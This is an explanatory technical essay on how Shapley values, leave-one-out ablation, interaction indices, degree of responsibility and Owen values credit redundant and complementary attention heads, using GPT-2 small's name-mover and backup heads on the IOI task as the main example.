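$$s_i = \frac{n\,\phi_i - D}{n-1}$$

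Since $n$ and $D$ are the same for every head, sorting by $s_i$ gives exactly the Shapley ranking. The formula also explains why, as the paper notes, a head with no effect can have a nonzero score, since such a head scores $-D/(n-1)$. The equivalence requires that all sizes have equal weight and that the rest of the model can respond freely to each removal. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the trained ranking for their main results because sampling takes a lot of compute in large models. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so the same sampler could rank the IOI heads by Shapley value for comparison with their LOO scores.

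## Whether shared credit reveals redundancy or hides it

A Shapley value can show that a component matters even when its leave-one-out (LOO) score is zero. By the null player axiom, a component with a nonzero value must change performance in at least one coalition. Ghorbani and Zou chose the Shapley value for scoring neurons mainly because it accounts for interactions between them. In Gong and colleagues' example, a primary component and its perfect backup each get a Shapley value of 1/2, so a researcher looking for components worth studying would find both with Shapley values but miss them with LOO.

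However, two components also get 1/2 each when the network needs both to work. Their Shapley values therefore show that both components matter, but not whether they are redundant.

### Equal shares for opposite reasons

Suppose that performance depends only on how many of $k$ components work, and that it is 0 when none work and 1 when all do. By symmetry the components have equal Shapley values, and by efficiency those values sum to 1. Each component therefore gets $1/k$, however many of them the network needs. With five components:

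| The network needs | Losses it can survive | LOO score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 4 | 0 | 1/5 |
| Any three | 2 | 0 | 1/5 |
| All five | 0 | 1 | 1/5 |

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) uses the case where everything is needed to argue against Shapley values for a model's input variables. Its example is a model that multiplies $d$ independent variables, each with mean zero. If any variable is unknown, the expected output is 0, so each variable gets $1/d$ of the output, even if one is much larger than the others.

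### Self-duality

The Shapley value gives the same shares in these cases because of a property called self-duality. Every game $v$ has a dual game:

$$v^*(S) = v(N) - v(N \setminus S)$$

For a network, $v(S)$ is the performance when only the components in $S$ work, and its dual $v^*(S)$ is the performance lost when only those components are ablated. If any one component suffices, ablating a set reduces performance only if the set contains every component, so $v^*(S)$ is 1 when $S = N$ and 0 otherwise. This is the game where all components are needed. Taking the dual again gives back the original game. The game where any three of five components suffice is its own dual.

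*Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) explains the dual game in terms of votes. A coalition wins the original game if it can pass a proposal, and it wins the dual game if it can block one. The Shapley–Shubik index, which is the Shapley value applied to voting, gives each voter the same power in both games.

The same is true of any game. In the dual, the marginal contribution of component $i$ to a coalition $S$ is

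$$v^*(S \cup \{i\}) - v^*(S) = v(N \setminus S) - v(N \setminus (S \cup \{i\}))$$

The right-hand side is what $i$ adds, in the original game, to the coalition of all components outside $S$ except $i$. If $S$ has $s$ members, that coalition has $n-1-s$. The Shapley value gives these two sizes the same weight, so the average over all coalitions doesn't change.

The curve $g_i(p)$ gives a component's average contribution when every other component works with probability $p$. Taking the dual flips this curve from left to right, which swaps the LOO and add-one-in scores at its two ends. The area under the curve (the Shapley value) and the height at its midpoint (the Banzhaf value) stay the same, so Banzhaf values can't distinguish a game from its dual either.

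The problem extends beyond interchangeable components. As a coalition grows, a component's contribution never falls in a convex game, as with complements, and never rises in a concave game, as with substitutes. According to *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008), the dual of a convex game is concave. Every convex game therefore has a concave counterpart with the same Shapley values.

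For example, take three components, E, A and A′, in two different networks:

| The network works if | LOO scores of E, A, A′ | Shapley values of E, A, A′ |
|---|---|---|
| E works, and so does A or A′ | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| E works, or A and A′ both work | 0, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |

These two games are duals, and Abe uses the same pair in a proof, generalized to any number of players. The first network is the glove game, in which E is essential. The second network still works without E because A and A′ can replace it together, though neither is useful alone. Anyone who concluded from E's Shapley value of 2/3 that the network can't work without E would be wrong about the second network.

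### Whether the two scores together reveal redundancy

Since the LOO scores differ between these networks, a researcher could report both the Shapley value and the LOO score and compare them. With two components, the Shapley value exceeds the LOO score by half of the components' overlap. The overlap is positive for substitutes and negative for complements, so the sign of the difference always distinguishes them.

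With more components it is less reliable. In the table of five components, the gap is $+1/5$ both when any one suffices and when any three do, although in the second case a component achieves nothing without two others. The general formula shows another problem. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use the fact that the Shapley value splits each interaction, or dividend $m(S)$, equally among the members of the coalition $S$. LOO gives it to each member in full, so

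$$\phi_i - \text{LOO}_i = -\sum_{S \ni i,\ |S| \ge 2} \left(1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\right) m(S)$$

The gap between a component's Shapley value and its LOO score adds up all of the component's interactions, so a substitute and a complement can cancel out. Suppose a network earns 1 point if A or B works and another point if A and C both work. A adds 0 when only B is present, 2 when only C is present, and 1 when both or neither are. Its LOO score is 1 and its Shapley value is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$, the same as for an independent component worth 1. A's average contribution is 1 at every coalition size, so weighting the sizes differently would not distinguish A from that component either.

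In this network, B and C still have gaps of $+1/2$ and $-1/2$, which show that something interacts. But even that clue can disappear. Suppose that four components earn one point for each of these conditions: A or B works, B and C both work, C or D works, and D and A both work. Each component now has one substitute and one complement. All four LOO scores and all four Shapley values are 1, exactly as for four independent components, but joint removals give different results:

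| Removed | Loss in this network | Loss if all four were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Any one component | 1 | 1 |
| A and B (substitutes) | 3 | 2 |
| B and C (complements) | 1 | 2 |
| A and C (no direct interaction) | 2 | 2 |

Real attention heads also have both kinds of relationship. GPT-2 small's name movers depend on earlier heads to guide them, and backup heads can partly replace them. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured each head's total interaction with the rest of the model on the name-completion (IOI) task. They compared the drop in logit difference from removing a head's normal output with the gain from inserting that output into a run on a sentence with different names. For the name mover with the largest gain, inserting the output raised the logit difference by 2.58, while removing it lowered the logit difference by only 0.29.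 The large gap between these effects correctly suggests that other heads can replace this one.

For some backups, the total was misleading. One had a total interaction of only −0.07, so it looked almost independent, but ablating the name movers raised the effect of removing it from 0.05 to 0.31. Three others had negative totals, which could suggest that they substitute for the name movers, but ablating the name movers changed their effects by at most 0.02. Like the gap between Shapley and LOO, the total can mislead because it combines all of a head's interactions into one number. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit for signed scores of pairs of inputs.

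### Preemption and overdetermination

Even when two components are clearly substitutes, they may not both have contributed to the output. Philosophers illustrate this problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. If the rocks hit together, and either would have broken the bottle on its own, the case is symmetric overdetermination. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle just before Billy's would have, the case is preemption.

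Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, classifies backup heads as a case of preemption. He notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models, and that the effects of several causes in these models usually add up. When they do, ablating one component at a time can still detect each cause, as it does for duplicate components measured by the logit difference.

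Mueller also writes that simple ablation would find the primary component but miss the backup. This is true only when the backup is imperfect. If Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, but Billy is throwing too and never misses, stopping Suzy doesn't save the bottle, so her throw has no measurable effect either. In GPT-2 small, the backups are imperfect, but leave-one-out ablation still measures only a small effect for the primary components.

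The Shapley value gives Suzy and Billy 1/2 each in both stories. It depends only on whether the bottle would break under each combination of throws, and those results are the same whichever rock arrives first. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) argues more generally that Shapley attributions measure marginal contributions and don't identify the causes of a particular event.

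Identifying the actual cause requires information about what happened between the suspected cause and the outcome. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts a definition from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern that allows an analyst to hold other variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. In the preemption story, Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If that fact is held fixed and Suzy's throw is removed, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw is a cause. No similar step makes Billy's throw a cause. If both rocks hit at the same time, neither throw passes the test alone, but the two together do.

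For attention heads, the equivalent test is to remove the primaries while freezing the backups at their outputs from the intact model. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran a version of this test on GPT-2 small, averaging over different choices of which later heads to freeze. The name movers' removal effect rose from 0.14 to 1.16, and the backups' fell from 0.74 to 0.60. This put the name movers ahead of the backups, in line with their larger direct contribution. The backups' 0.60 is consistent with the finding that they already contribute somewhat in the intact model.

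### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) proposes a score that does distinguish "any one suffices" from "all are needed". Let $r$ be the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on the suspected cause. The cause's degree of responsibility is $1/(r+1)$, or 0 if it isn't a cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five voters must switch sides before any single vote matters, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every winning vote is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

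If a network needs any $t$ of its $k$ components, $k - t$ others must fail before a given component becomes critical, so its degree of responsibility is $1/(k-t+1)$. With five components, the degree is 1/5 when one suffices, 1/3 when three are needed and 1 when all five are needed. The Shapley value is 1/5 in all three cases.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure fault tolerance. If any one of three components can do a job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system survives the loss of any two. In a highly fault-tolerant system, no component should have a high degree of responsibility.

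The degree of responsibility also separates the two networks with components E, A and A′. When E is essential, the degrees are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. When A and A′ together can replace E, all three degrees are 1/2, even though E belongs to two pairs whose removal stops the network, while A and A′ belong to one each. The degree depends only on the size of the smallest such group a component belongs to, whereas the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 also reflect the number of groups. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticizes the degree of responsibility for this omission, using an example with the same structure.

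The degree also requires a yes-or-no outcome, so a researcher using logit difference has to choose a cutoff. Gong and colleagues measured a logit difference of 2.57 in the intact GPT-2 small, about 2.3 after removing either the name movers or their backups, and 1.27 after removing both. Each group has a degree of 1/2 if failure means falling below 2, but a degree of 1 if it means falling below 2.4.

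The credit a backup gets also depends on what the analyst includes in the model. If the model includes only who throws and whether the bottle breaks, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, the same as their Shapley values. If it also includes whose rock hits, Billy's degree is 0. Suzy's is then 1 if the analyst may consider a case where she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw still misses, and 1/2 if the analyst must rule out that case as unreasonable. Freezing a backup head after removing its primary similarly puts the network in a state it would not enter on its own. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causality that takes into account how normal such cases are.

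### Objections to averaging

Kumar and colleagues also question whether averaging marginal contributions is a sensible way to explain anything. Each marginal contribution measures what a component adds in a specific situation, such as when another particular component is missing. People who ask for explanations usually care about some of these situations more than others.

The paper's example is a beetle that grows long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature because it is necessary, while neither mutation is. According to the paper, dividing the credit among all three conflicts with this preference. If the beetle has both mutations, though, this is the game in which E is essential. The temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the Shapley value ranks the necessary cause first. The objection still has force because this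 ranking isn't evidence that the temperature is necessary. The temperature would also get 2/3 if it were sufficient on its own and the two mutations together could replace it.

Averaging is easier to defend when someone expects to lose many components and doesn't know which ones. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, scores averaged over many random ablations predicted the effects of further random ablations much better than leave-one-out scores. This doesn't show that an average describes the intact network well.

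Another of the paper's objections is that counting a copy of one variable as a separate player can change the Shapley value of another. Suppose a model uses variables A and B, and an analyst adds a variable C that always equals B. The model's predictions don't change. Before the addition, half the weight in A's Shapley value goes to what A adds when B is already known. Afterwards, two-thirds does, because A is more likely to come after at least one of the two copies.

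This objection is weaker for networks in one respect, because two duplicate heads are physically separate and can fail separately. Counting them as two players therefore reflects a fact about the network. The researcher still has to choose whether to score heads, groups of heads or single neurons.

Kumar and colleagues discuss one proposed remedy, asymmetric Shapley values, which average over only some of the possible orders. If those orders always place causes before their effects, a variable that only repeats an earlier one gets zero and leaves the other scores unchanged. With a primary component and a dormant backup, always restoring the primary first would give it all the credit. But the researcher has to know which component is the primary before computing the scores. Layer order doesn't settle this in GPT-2 small, where at least one name mover and one of its backups are in the same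 layer. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's reliance on prior knowledge a significant limitation.

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) goes further and shows that, for some models, variables irrelevant to a prediction have nonzero Shapley values and relevant ones have values of zero. Relevant components of a network can also have a Shapley value of zero. Each neuron in the earlier pair does, even though removing either one does damage.

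### Use, survival and removal

How useful equal credit is depends on whether the researcher wants to know what the intact network uses, what could sustain the behavior after damage, or what must be removed to stop it.

In intact GPT-2 small, the name movers produce most of the behavior, so the nearly equal Shapley values of the name movers and the backups misrepresent how much each group contributes. However, nearly equal credit accurately describes what could sustain the behavior, because the model performs about equally well with either group alone.

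Stopping the behavior requires removing both groups, and even that leaves about half of the logit difference. The game $v$ measures how much of the behavior a set of components can sustain, and its dual $v^*$ measures how much removing the set would stop. Because the Shapley value is self-dual, a component receives the same value under $v$ and $v^*$, although the sets a researcher needs for sustaining and stopping the behavior can be very different. If any one of five components suffices, keeping one sustains the behavior, but stopping it requires removing all five. If all five are needed, sustaining the behavior requires keeping all five, and removing any one stops it.

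Removing a set of components may stop a behavior by damaging something more general. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested a gradient-based ranking of heads in Qwen3-1.7B. It matched the strongest methods at disrupting four of five tasks. On three tasks, though, removing the top-ranked heads damaged the model's other tasks more, on average, than the target task. Many of the same heads ranked near the top for several tasks, which suggests that the ranking found components many tasks share.

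Removing more components doesn't always do more damage, either. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit with their outputs on a sentence with different names, which lowered the logit difference by about 4.8. Doing the same to all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.7. The other 118 heads help while the circuit works, but they push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is removed. Shapley values for all 144 heads would sum to 3.7, which is less than the damage from removing the 26 circuit heads alone.

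## Measurements that identify substitutes directly

Shapley values can't distinguish two heads that can replace each other from two heads that must both work, but four measurements can: performance with both heads, with each head alone, and with neither. If performance with neither is 0, the overlap between heads A and B is

$$v(\{A\}) + v(\{B\}) - v(\{A,B\})$$

The overlap is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ when either head suffices, $0 + 0 - 1 = -1$ when both are needed, and 0 when the heads do separate jobs. Several methods measure this overlap, or something close to it, inside a large network. They differ mainly in what the other components do during the measurement.

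### Removing components in pairs

The simplest method is to ablate $i$ alone, $j$ alone and then both, leaving all other components intact. The excess loss is the joint loss minus the sum of the two separate losses, so it is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. For GPT-2 small's name movers and backups, treated as two groups, the excess loss is 0.72, the same as their overlap. Testing every pair of the model's 144 heads would take 10,296 joint ablations.

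This test fails when a third component can fill in. If any one of three components suffices, the network still works after losing two, so every pair has an excess loss of 0.

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999, avoids this failure by repeating the test against every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S) = \delta_i(S \cup \{j\}) - \delta_i(S)$$

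Here $\delta_i(S)$ is the marginal contribution of $i$ to $S$, so $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is how much that contribution changes when $j$ is also present. The index is a weighted average of these changes:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

As in the Shapley value, every coalition size gets the same total weight, here $1/(n-1)$. The index is negative for substitutes and positive for complements, the opposite of the excess loss, because it measures performance instead of loss.

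| The network works if | Pair | Excess loss | Interaction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B works | A, B | +1 | −1 |
| A and B both work | A, B | −1 | +1 |
| any one of three works | any | 0 | −1/2 |
| all three work | any | −1 | +1/2 |
| E works, and so does A or A′ | A, A′ | +1 | −1/2 |
| | E, A | 0 | +1/2 |
| E works, or A and A′ both work | A, A′ | 0 | +1/2 |
| | E, A | +1 | −1/2 |
| any three of five work | any | 0 | 0 |

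The two networks with components E, A and A′ have identical Shapley values, but their interaction indices have opposite signs because replacing a game with its dual reverses the sign of every $\Delta_{ij}$ without changing the weights.

The same property means the index can be 0 even when components interact, so a researcher who saw only the index might conclude that they are independent. For example, the game in which any three of five components suffice is its own dual, so its index equals its own negative and must be 0. Two components in this network are complements when exactly one other component works and substitutes when exactly two others do, and these effects cancel in the average.

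The sign is also meaningful only if $v$ measures performance. Aghilar and colleagues consider a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing one or two of the inputs doesn't help to predict the output, so all three are needed. When $v$ is the model's output, however, the index for each pair is +1/4 if the output is 1 and −1/4 if it is 0. They use this example to argue that one signed number per pair can't represent how inputs cooperate. Part of the problem is the choice of $v$, though. If $v$ is instead the negative of the model's squared error, the index for every pair is +1/4 whatever the output, and a positive sign is correct for complements.

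### Removing from the intact network and restoring to the ablated one

With two components, the overlap also equals the add-one-in score minus the leave-one-out (LOO) score. A researcher can therefore look for substitutes without testing pairs, by computing both scores for each component. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another.

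In one direction, they run the model on a normal prompt and replace the signal on an edge with its value from an altered prompt, such as one with a different name. In the other, they run the model on the altered prompt and restore the edge's normal signal. Researchers call these procedures noising and denoising. The results depend on how the receiving component combines its inputs, which Chen's team describes with three kinds of logic gate. Their toy model has two heads, A and B, that feed one receiver:

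| Gate | Output with neither, A only, B only, both | Loss from removing A | Gain from restoring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OR | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ADDER | 0, 1, 1.5, 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

For a real model, Chen and colleagues run an existing circuit-finding method twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They label an edge AND if only the noising run finds it, OR if only the denoising run finds it, and ADDER if both do.

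They checked the labels on GPT-2 small's name-completion (IOI) task by removing one or two edges that led to the same receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing a single OR edge did little damage, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. These patterns match the definitions. But they measured damage with KL divergence, which can make independent edges look like mild substitutes, so the ADDER result is weaker evidence than the AND result.

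The OR gates almost always combined edges from heads with the same role. For example, several induction heads fed the same S-inhibition head, a type of head that steers the name movers away from the repeated name. AND gates usually combined edges from heads with different roles. The three name movers fed the final output through an ADDER gate. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' ablations, in which the name movers showed no sign of replacing one another, although other heads replaced them.

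Searching in both directions also gave more complete circuits. On three tasks, removing a circuit found with both directions did more damage than removing an equally large circuit found by noising alone. Repeated searches also produced more similar circuits, because a noising-only search may keep one edge of an OR gate and discard the others, and which edge it keeps can depend on its starting point. When the researchers kept only the circuit, the two kinds of circuit performed about equally well with two of the three search methods.

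The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising search keeps many more edges than the denoising search, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled AND. Chen's team therefore gives both circuits about the same number of edges, which reduces the errors, but partial substitutes still don't fit the scheme. If two heads are worth 0.8 each alone and 1 together, each has a removal score of 0.2 and a restoration score of 0.8, so whether they count as OR or ADDER depends on the cutoff. Reporting both scores avoids the cutoff, and the difference between them, 0.6, is the overlap.

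A more serious limit appears when duplicates depend on another component. Suppose the network needs E and either A or A′. Removing A has no effect because A′ still works, and restoring A to an ablated network has no effect because E is missing. A therefore scores zero on both measures. Chen avoids this case by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output, but real networks have many layers in between. Some search methods can still find one of the copies because they leave each removed edge out while testing later ones.

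Opposite relationships can cancel here too. In the earlier network of four components, each with one substitute and one complement, every component scores 1 in both directions, so they all look independent unless components are removed together.

### Removing the known heads first

If a researcher already knows which heads do the work, finding their backups requires far fewer measurements than testing all pairs. Gong and colleagues call their method conditional co-ablation. It has four steps:

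1. Ablate each candidate head in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
2. Ablate all the known primaries together.
3. Ablate each candidate again while the primaries are missing, and measure the further change.
4. Subtract the change in step 1 from the change in step 3.

For a candidate $u$ and a set of primaries $P$, the score is

$$\text{growth}_u = \mathcal{E}(z_P - z_{P \cup \{u\}}) - \mathcal{E}(z_\varnothing - z_{\{u\}})$$

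Here $z_M$ is the model's logits after ablating the set $M$. The function $\mathcal{E}$ is the average over prompts of the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. It measures how much the output changes and doesn't require a correct answer. With three primaries and 141 candidates, the method takes 283 passes over the prompts, plus one with the intact model.

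If the score used performance instead of $\mathcal{E}$, growth with a single primary would equal the excess loss from removing a pair. Removing one component raises the other's effect from 0 to 1 in the network where either suffices, and lowers it from 1 to 0 in the network where both are needed. Gong's team proves that with several primaries, the change in a candidate's effect includes its interactions with each primary and with every combination of them.

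The researchers tested how well different scores separated GPT-2 small's eight documented backups from the other 133 candidates. They measured this with ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup, so random ranking gives 0.5.

| Score | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
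| Ablation effect after removing the primaries, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Growth, counting only interactions between pairs | 0.927 |
| Similarity of activity to the primaries in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

The subtraction matters because many heads have large effects both before and after the primary heads are ablated. Interactions between more than two heads add little, since counting only pairs gives nearly the same result. The gap between single ablation and conditional co-ablation depends on what replaces a head's output. With zero ablation they score 0.603 and 0.941, and with mean ablation they score 0.753 and 0.974.

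The similarity score does almost as well without ablating anything. It measures how closely the size of a head's output rises and falls with the primaries' outputs across prompts. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of the intact model can miss a dormant backup, but their proof doesn't cover the similarity score, because that score compares the candidate with the primaries.

Despite the high ROC-AUC, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads are documented backups, and the top 20 contain six. The other highly ranked heads may also be backups, because the eight documented backups supply only about half of the compensation from attention heads.

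Gong's team repeated their freezing test with the top eight heads. With the primaries removed, freezing these heads at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.90. The further drop was 0.57 for the eight documented backups and about 0.27 for random sets of eight, though results for the random sets varied widely. Some of the undocumented heads in the top eight therefore probably help to compensate.

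A second check gave weaker support. The researchers compared removing the primaries and the top eight heads with removing the primaries and the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart, only somewhat closer than the 1.24 for random heads. The output probabilities matched better, with a KL divergence of 0.17 compared with 0.47 for random heads. The method therefore finds heads that take part in the compensation, but removing them doesn't reproduce the effect of removing the documented backups.

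The researcher must supply the primaries, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal caused and in how far removal moved the output. With 16 such sets as the primaries, the average ROC-AUC was 0.40, so the method responds to the particular heads removed, not just to damage in general. Someone studying a new behavior must therefore first find the primaries by another method. LOO scores are a poor choice when backups hide the primaries' effects, but ranking heads by their direct contributions to the output can work.

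Growth also can't show which heads are the primaries. In GPT-2 small, the loss from removing either the name movers or the backups grows by the same 0.72 once the other group is gone. The score misses duplicates that each add a fixed amount to the logits, because removing one doesn't change the other's effect on them.

In other mechanisms, growth scores correlated weakly with the repair measured by freezing individual heads. Across 12 cases involving four kinds of primary heads, the correlation was positive in 11, and the average rank correlation was 0.12.

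### Pinning later heads

Freezing can also reveal the contribution of a primary that backups hide, as the test in *Slaying the Hydra* showed for the name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replace the outputs of a group $M$ with its outputs on an altered prompt, pin a set $W$ of later components to their intact values, and compute

$$Y(\text{intact}) - Y(M \text{ replaced},\ W \text{ pinned})$$

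where $Y$ is the logit difference. They average over choices of $W$ because they usually don't know which later components would respond.

Pinning raised the name movers' score from 0.14 to 1.16, so responses by later heads had hidden at least 1.02 of the name movers' effect. The backups' score fell from 0.74 to 0.60, so the responses to their removal had made the damage slightly worse.

Pinning distinguishes a primary from its backup, which performance under ordinary ablations can't do. In the earlier example of a primary that adds 2 to the logit difference and a backup that fully replaces it, the primary scores 0 with nothing pinned and 2 with the backup pinned. The backup scores 0 either way.

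Pinning doesn't change the scores of the two duplicates in that example, because they don't respond to each other. If accuracy is the measure, both score 0 with or without pinning, so the researcher has to remove them together to find them.

Pinning can block only responses that occur after the removed component. GPT-2 small's name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero. Head 9.0 is documented as a backup, but its output can't change when the name movers are removed, because it is in the same layer as two of them and an earlier layer than the third. It can make up for them only with what it already contributes, which later rescaling may magnify.

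The scores also depend on how many later heads the researcher pins, and Vaidyanathan's team doesn't give that number for the four figures above. Pinning every later head during training lowered the scores of their learned rankings on GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. That isn't surprising, because removal tests let the rest of the network respond. Removing only a primary head with a good backup does little, even though that head scores high under pinning.

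### Minimum, standalone and maximum contributions

Another approach is to report the range of a component's marginal contributions instead of their average. Aghilar and colleagues did this for ten heads in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit: the three name movers, four S-inhibition heads, and one head from each of the three types that help detect the repeated name. They measured the logit difference for all 1,024 combinations of these heads, replacing each removed head's output with its average. They left the model's other 134 heads intact.

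For each head, they recorded its smallest contribution to any coalition, its largest, and its standalone contribution, which is what it adds when the other nine are missing. They then split the largest contribution into three parts:

- The unique part is the minimum.
- The redundant part is the standalone contribution minus the minimum.
- The synergistic part is the maximum minus the standalone contribution.

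In a network with two components, this separates the cases that the Shapley value can't:

| | Minimum | Standalone | Maximum | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Separate jobs, worth 1/2 each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Because a Shapley value is a weighted average of marginal contributions, it must lie between the minimum and the maximum. The published figures therefore limit each head's Shapley value in the ten-head game, even though Aghilar's team didn't report the values themselves:

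| Head | Role | Minimum | Standalone | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.13 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |

Head 9.6's Shapley value lies between −1.21 and 0.19. The standalone contribution has a tenth of the weight, which raises the lower bound to −1.08. Four of the ten heads have minimums above 0.19, so their Shapley values must be higher than this name mover's. Because 9.6's backups work in every coalition and can hide its contribution, the low ranking doesn't show that 9.6 is unimportant in the intact model.

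The paper wrongly describes the standalone contribution as the usual activation-patching score and concludes that patching nearly misses heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11. The standalone contribution is measured by restoring one head to a network in which all ten are ablated, so it is an add-one-in score within the group. LOO scores could rank the heads differently. The paper doesn't report them, although they can be calculated from its 1,024 measurements.

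The paper also says that pairs of heads with the same role are mainly redundant, but its table reports more synergy than redundancy for pairs of name movers and pairs of S-inhibition heads, contrary to the table's caption. The paper measures a pair's redundancy by the largest negative value of $\Delta_{ij}$ over all coalitions, and its synergy by the largest positive value. For pairs of name movers, the average synergy was 0.272 and the average redundancy was 0.165. For pairs of S-inhibition heads, the averages were 0.200 and 0.039.

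A second analysis with 26 heads found slightly more redundancy than synergy among name movers (0.236 compared with 0.203). However, the four heads it counted as name movers include head 10.10, which Wang and colleagues classify as a backup, so three of the six name-mover pairs include that head.

Wang and colleagues identified head 9.6 as one of the three primary name movers, but the paper attributes the head's negative minimum to its being a backup. None of the ten heads is a documented backup, so the experiment can't show whether the method separates backups from primaries. The minimum may instead be negative because head 9.6 copies the wrong name when the heads that guide its attention are missing.

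Head 9.6 also shows a weakness in the definition of redundancy. Its redundant part is 1.37, about seven times its largest contribution to any coalition. Most of that figure comes from the coalition in which the head does the most harm, and that harm doesn't show that another head can do the same job.

The three parts can also fail to identify real duplicates. If a network needs E and either A or A′, all three components have a minimum of 0, a standalone contribution of 0 and a maximum of 1. The method classifies each as purely synergistic, although A and A′ are interchangeable and E is essential. The pair scores capture this difference, with a redundancy of 1 for A and A′ and a synergy of 1 for E and A. When any three of five components suffice, each pair has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 1, whereas its interaction index was 0.

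Each pair score depends on a single extreme coalition out of 256. Aghilar and colleagues averaged each measurement over 30 prompts and repeated the experiment with five samples of prompts, but taking the largest of many noisy values still tends to exaggerate both redundancy and synergy. The results are clearest for pairs with one score near zero. For example, a head that detects repeated names and the induction head had a redundancy of 0.226 and a synergy of 0.000, which suggests that they can partly replace each other.

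### Treating a redundant group as one player

A researcher who has evidence that some components are substitutes can score them as a single player, which is either entirely present or entirely absent. The group's LOO score is the value lost by removing all its members. With ten essential components and two duplicates, each duplicate scored separately has a LOO score of 0 and a Shapley value of 1/132. As one player, the pair has a LOO score of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/11, the same as each essential component.

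The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, keeps the group's score but also divides it among the members. It averages marginal contributions only over orders in which the members of each group return one directly after another. Take the network that needs E and either A or A′, with A and A′ as a group:

| Order | E | A | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, A, A′ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
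| E, A′, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, A′, E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A′, A, E | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Owen value | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The Owen value leaves out the two orders in which E returns between A and A′. In both, E gets credit because one copy is already present. Without those orders, the two copies together get as much credit as E.

With ten essential components, each duplicate's Owen value is 1/22, about six times its Shapley value. That is still half of an essential component's share, so a ranking of individual components would put both duplicates last. To prune the network, an engineer should rank the groups and keep at least one member of each important group. The Owen value also doesn't identify which group member is the primary. A primary and a backup that restores 90% of performance still split their group's credit 55 to 45.

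Grouping components can change their combined Shapley value even when they aren't substitutes. If a network needs all three of its components, each has a Shapley value of 1/3. Treating two of them as one player reduces their combined credit from 2/3 to 1/2. Grouping components therefore requires evidence other than the group's new score.

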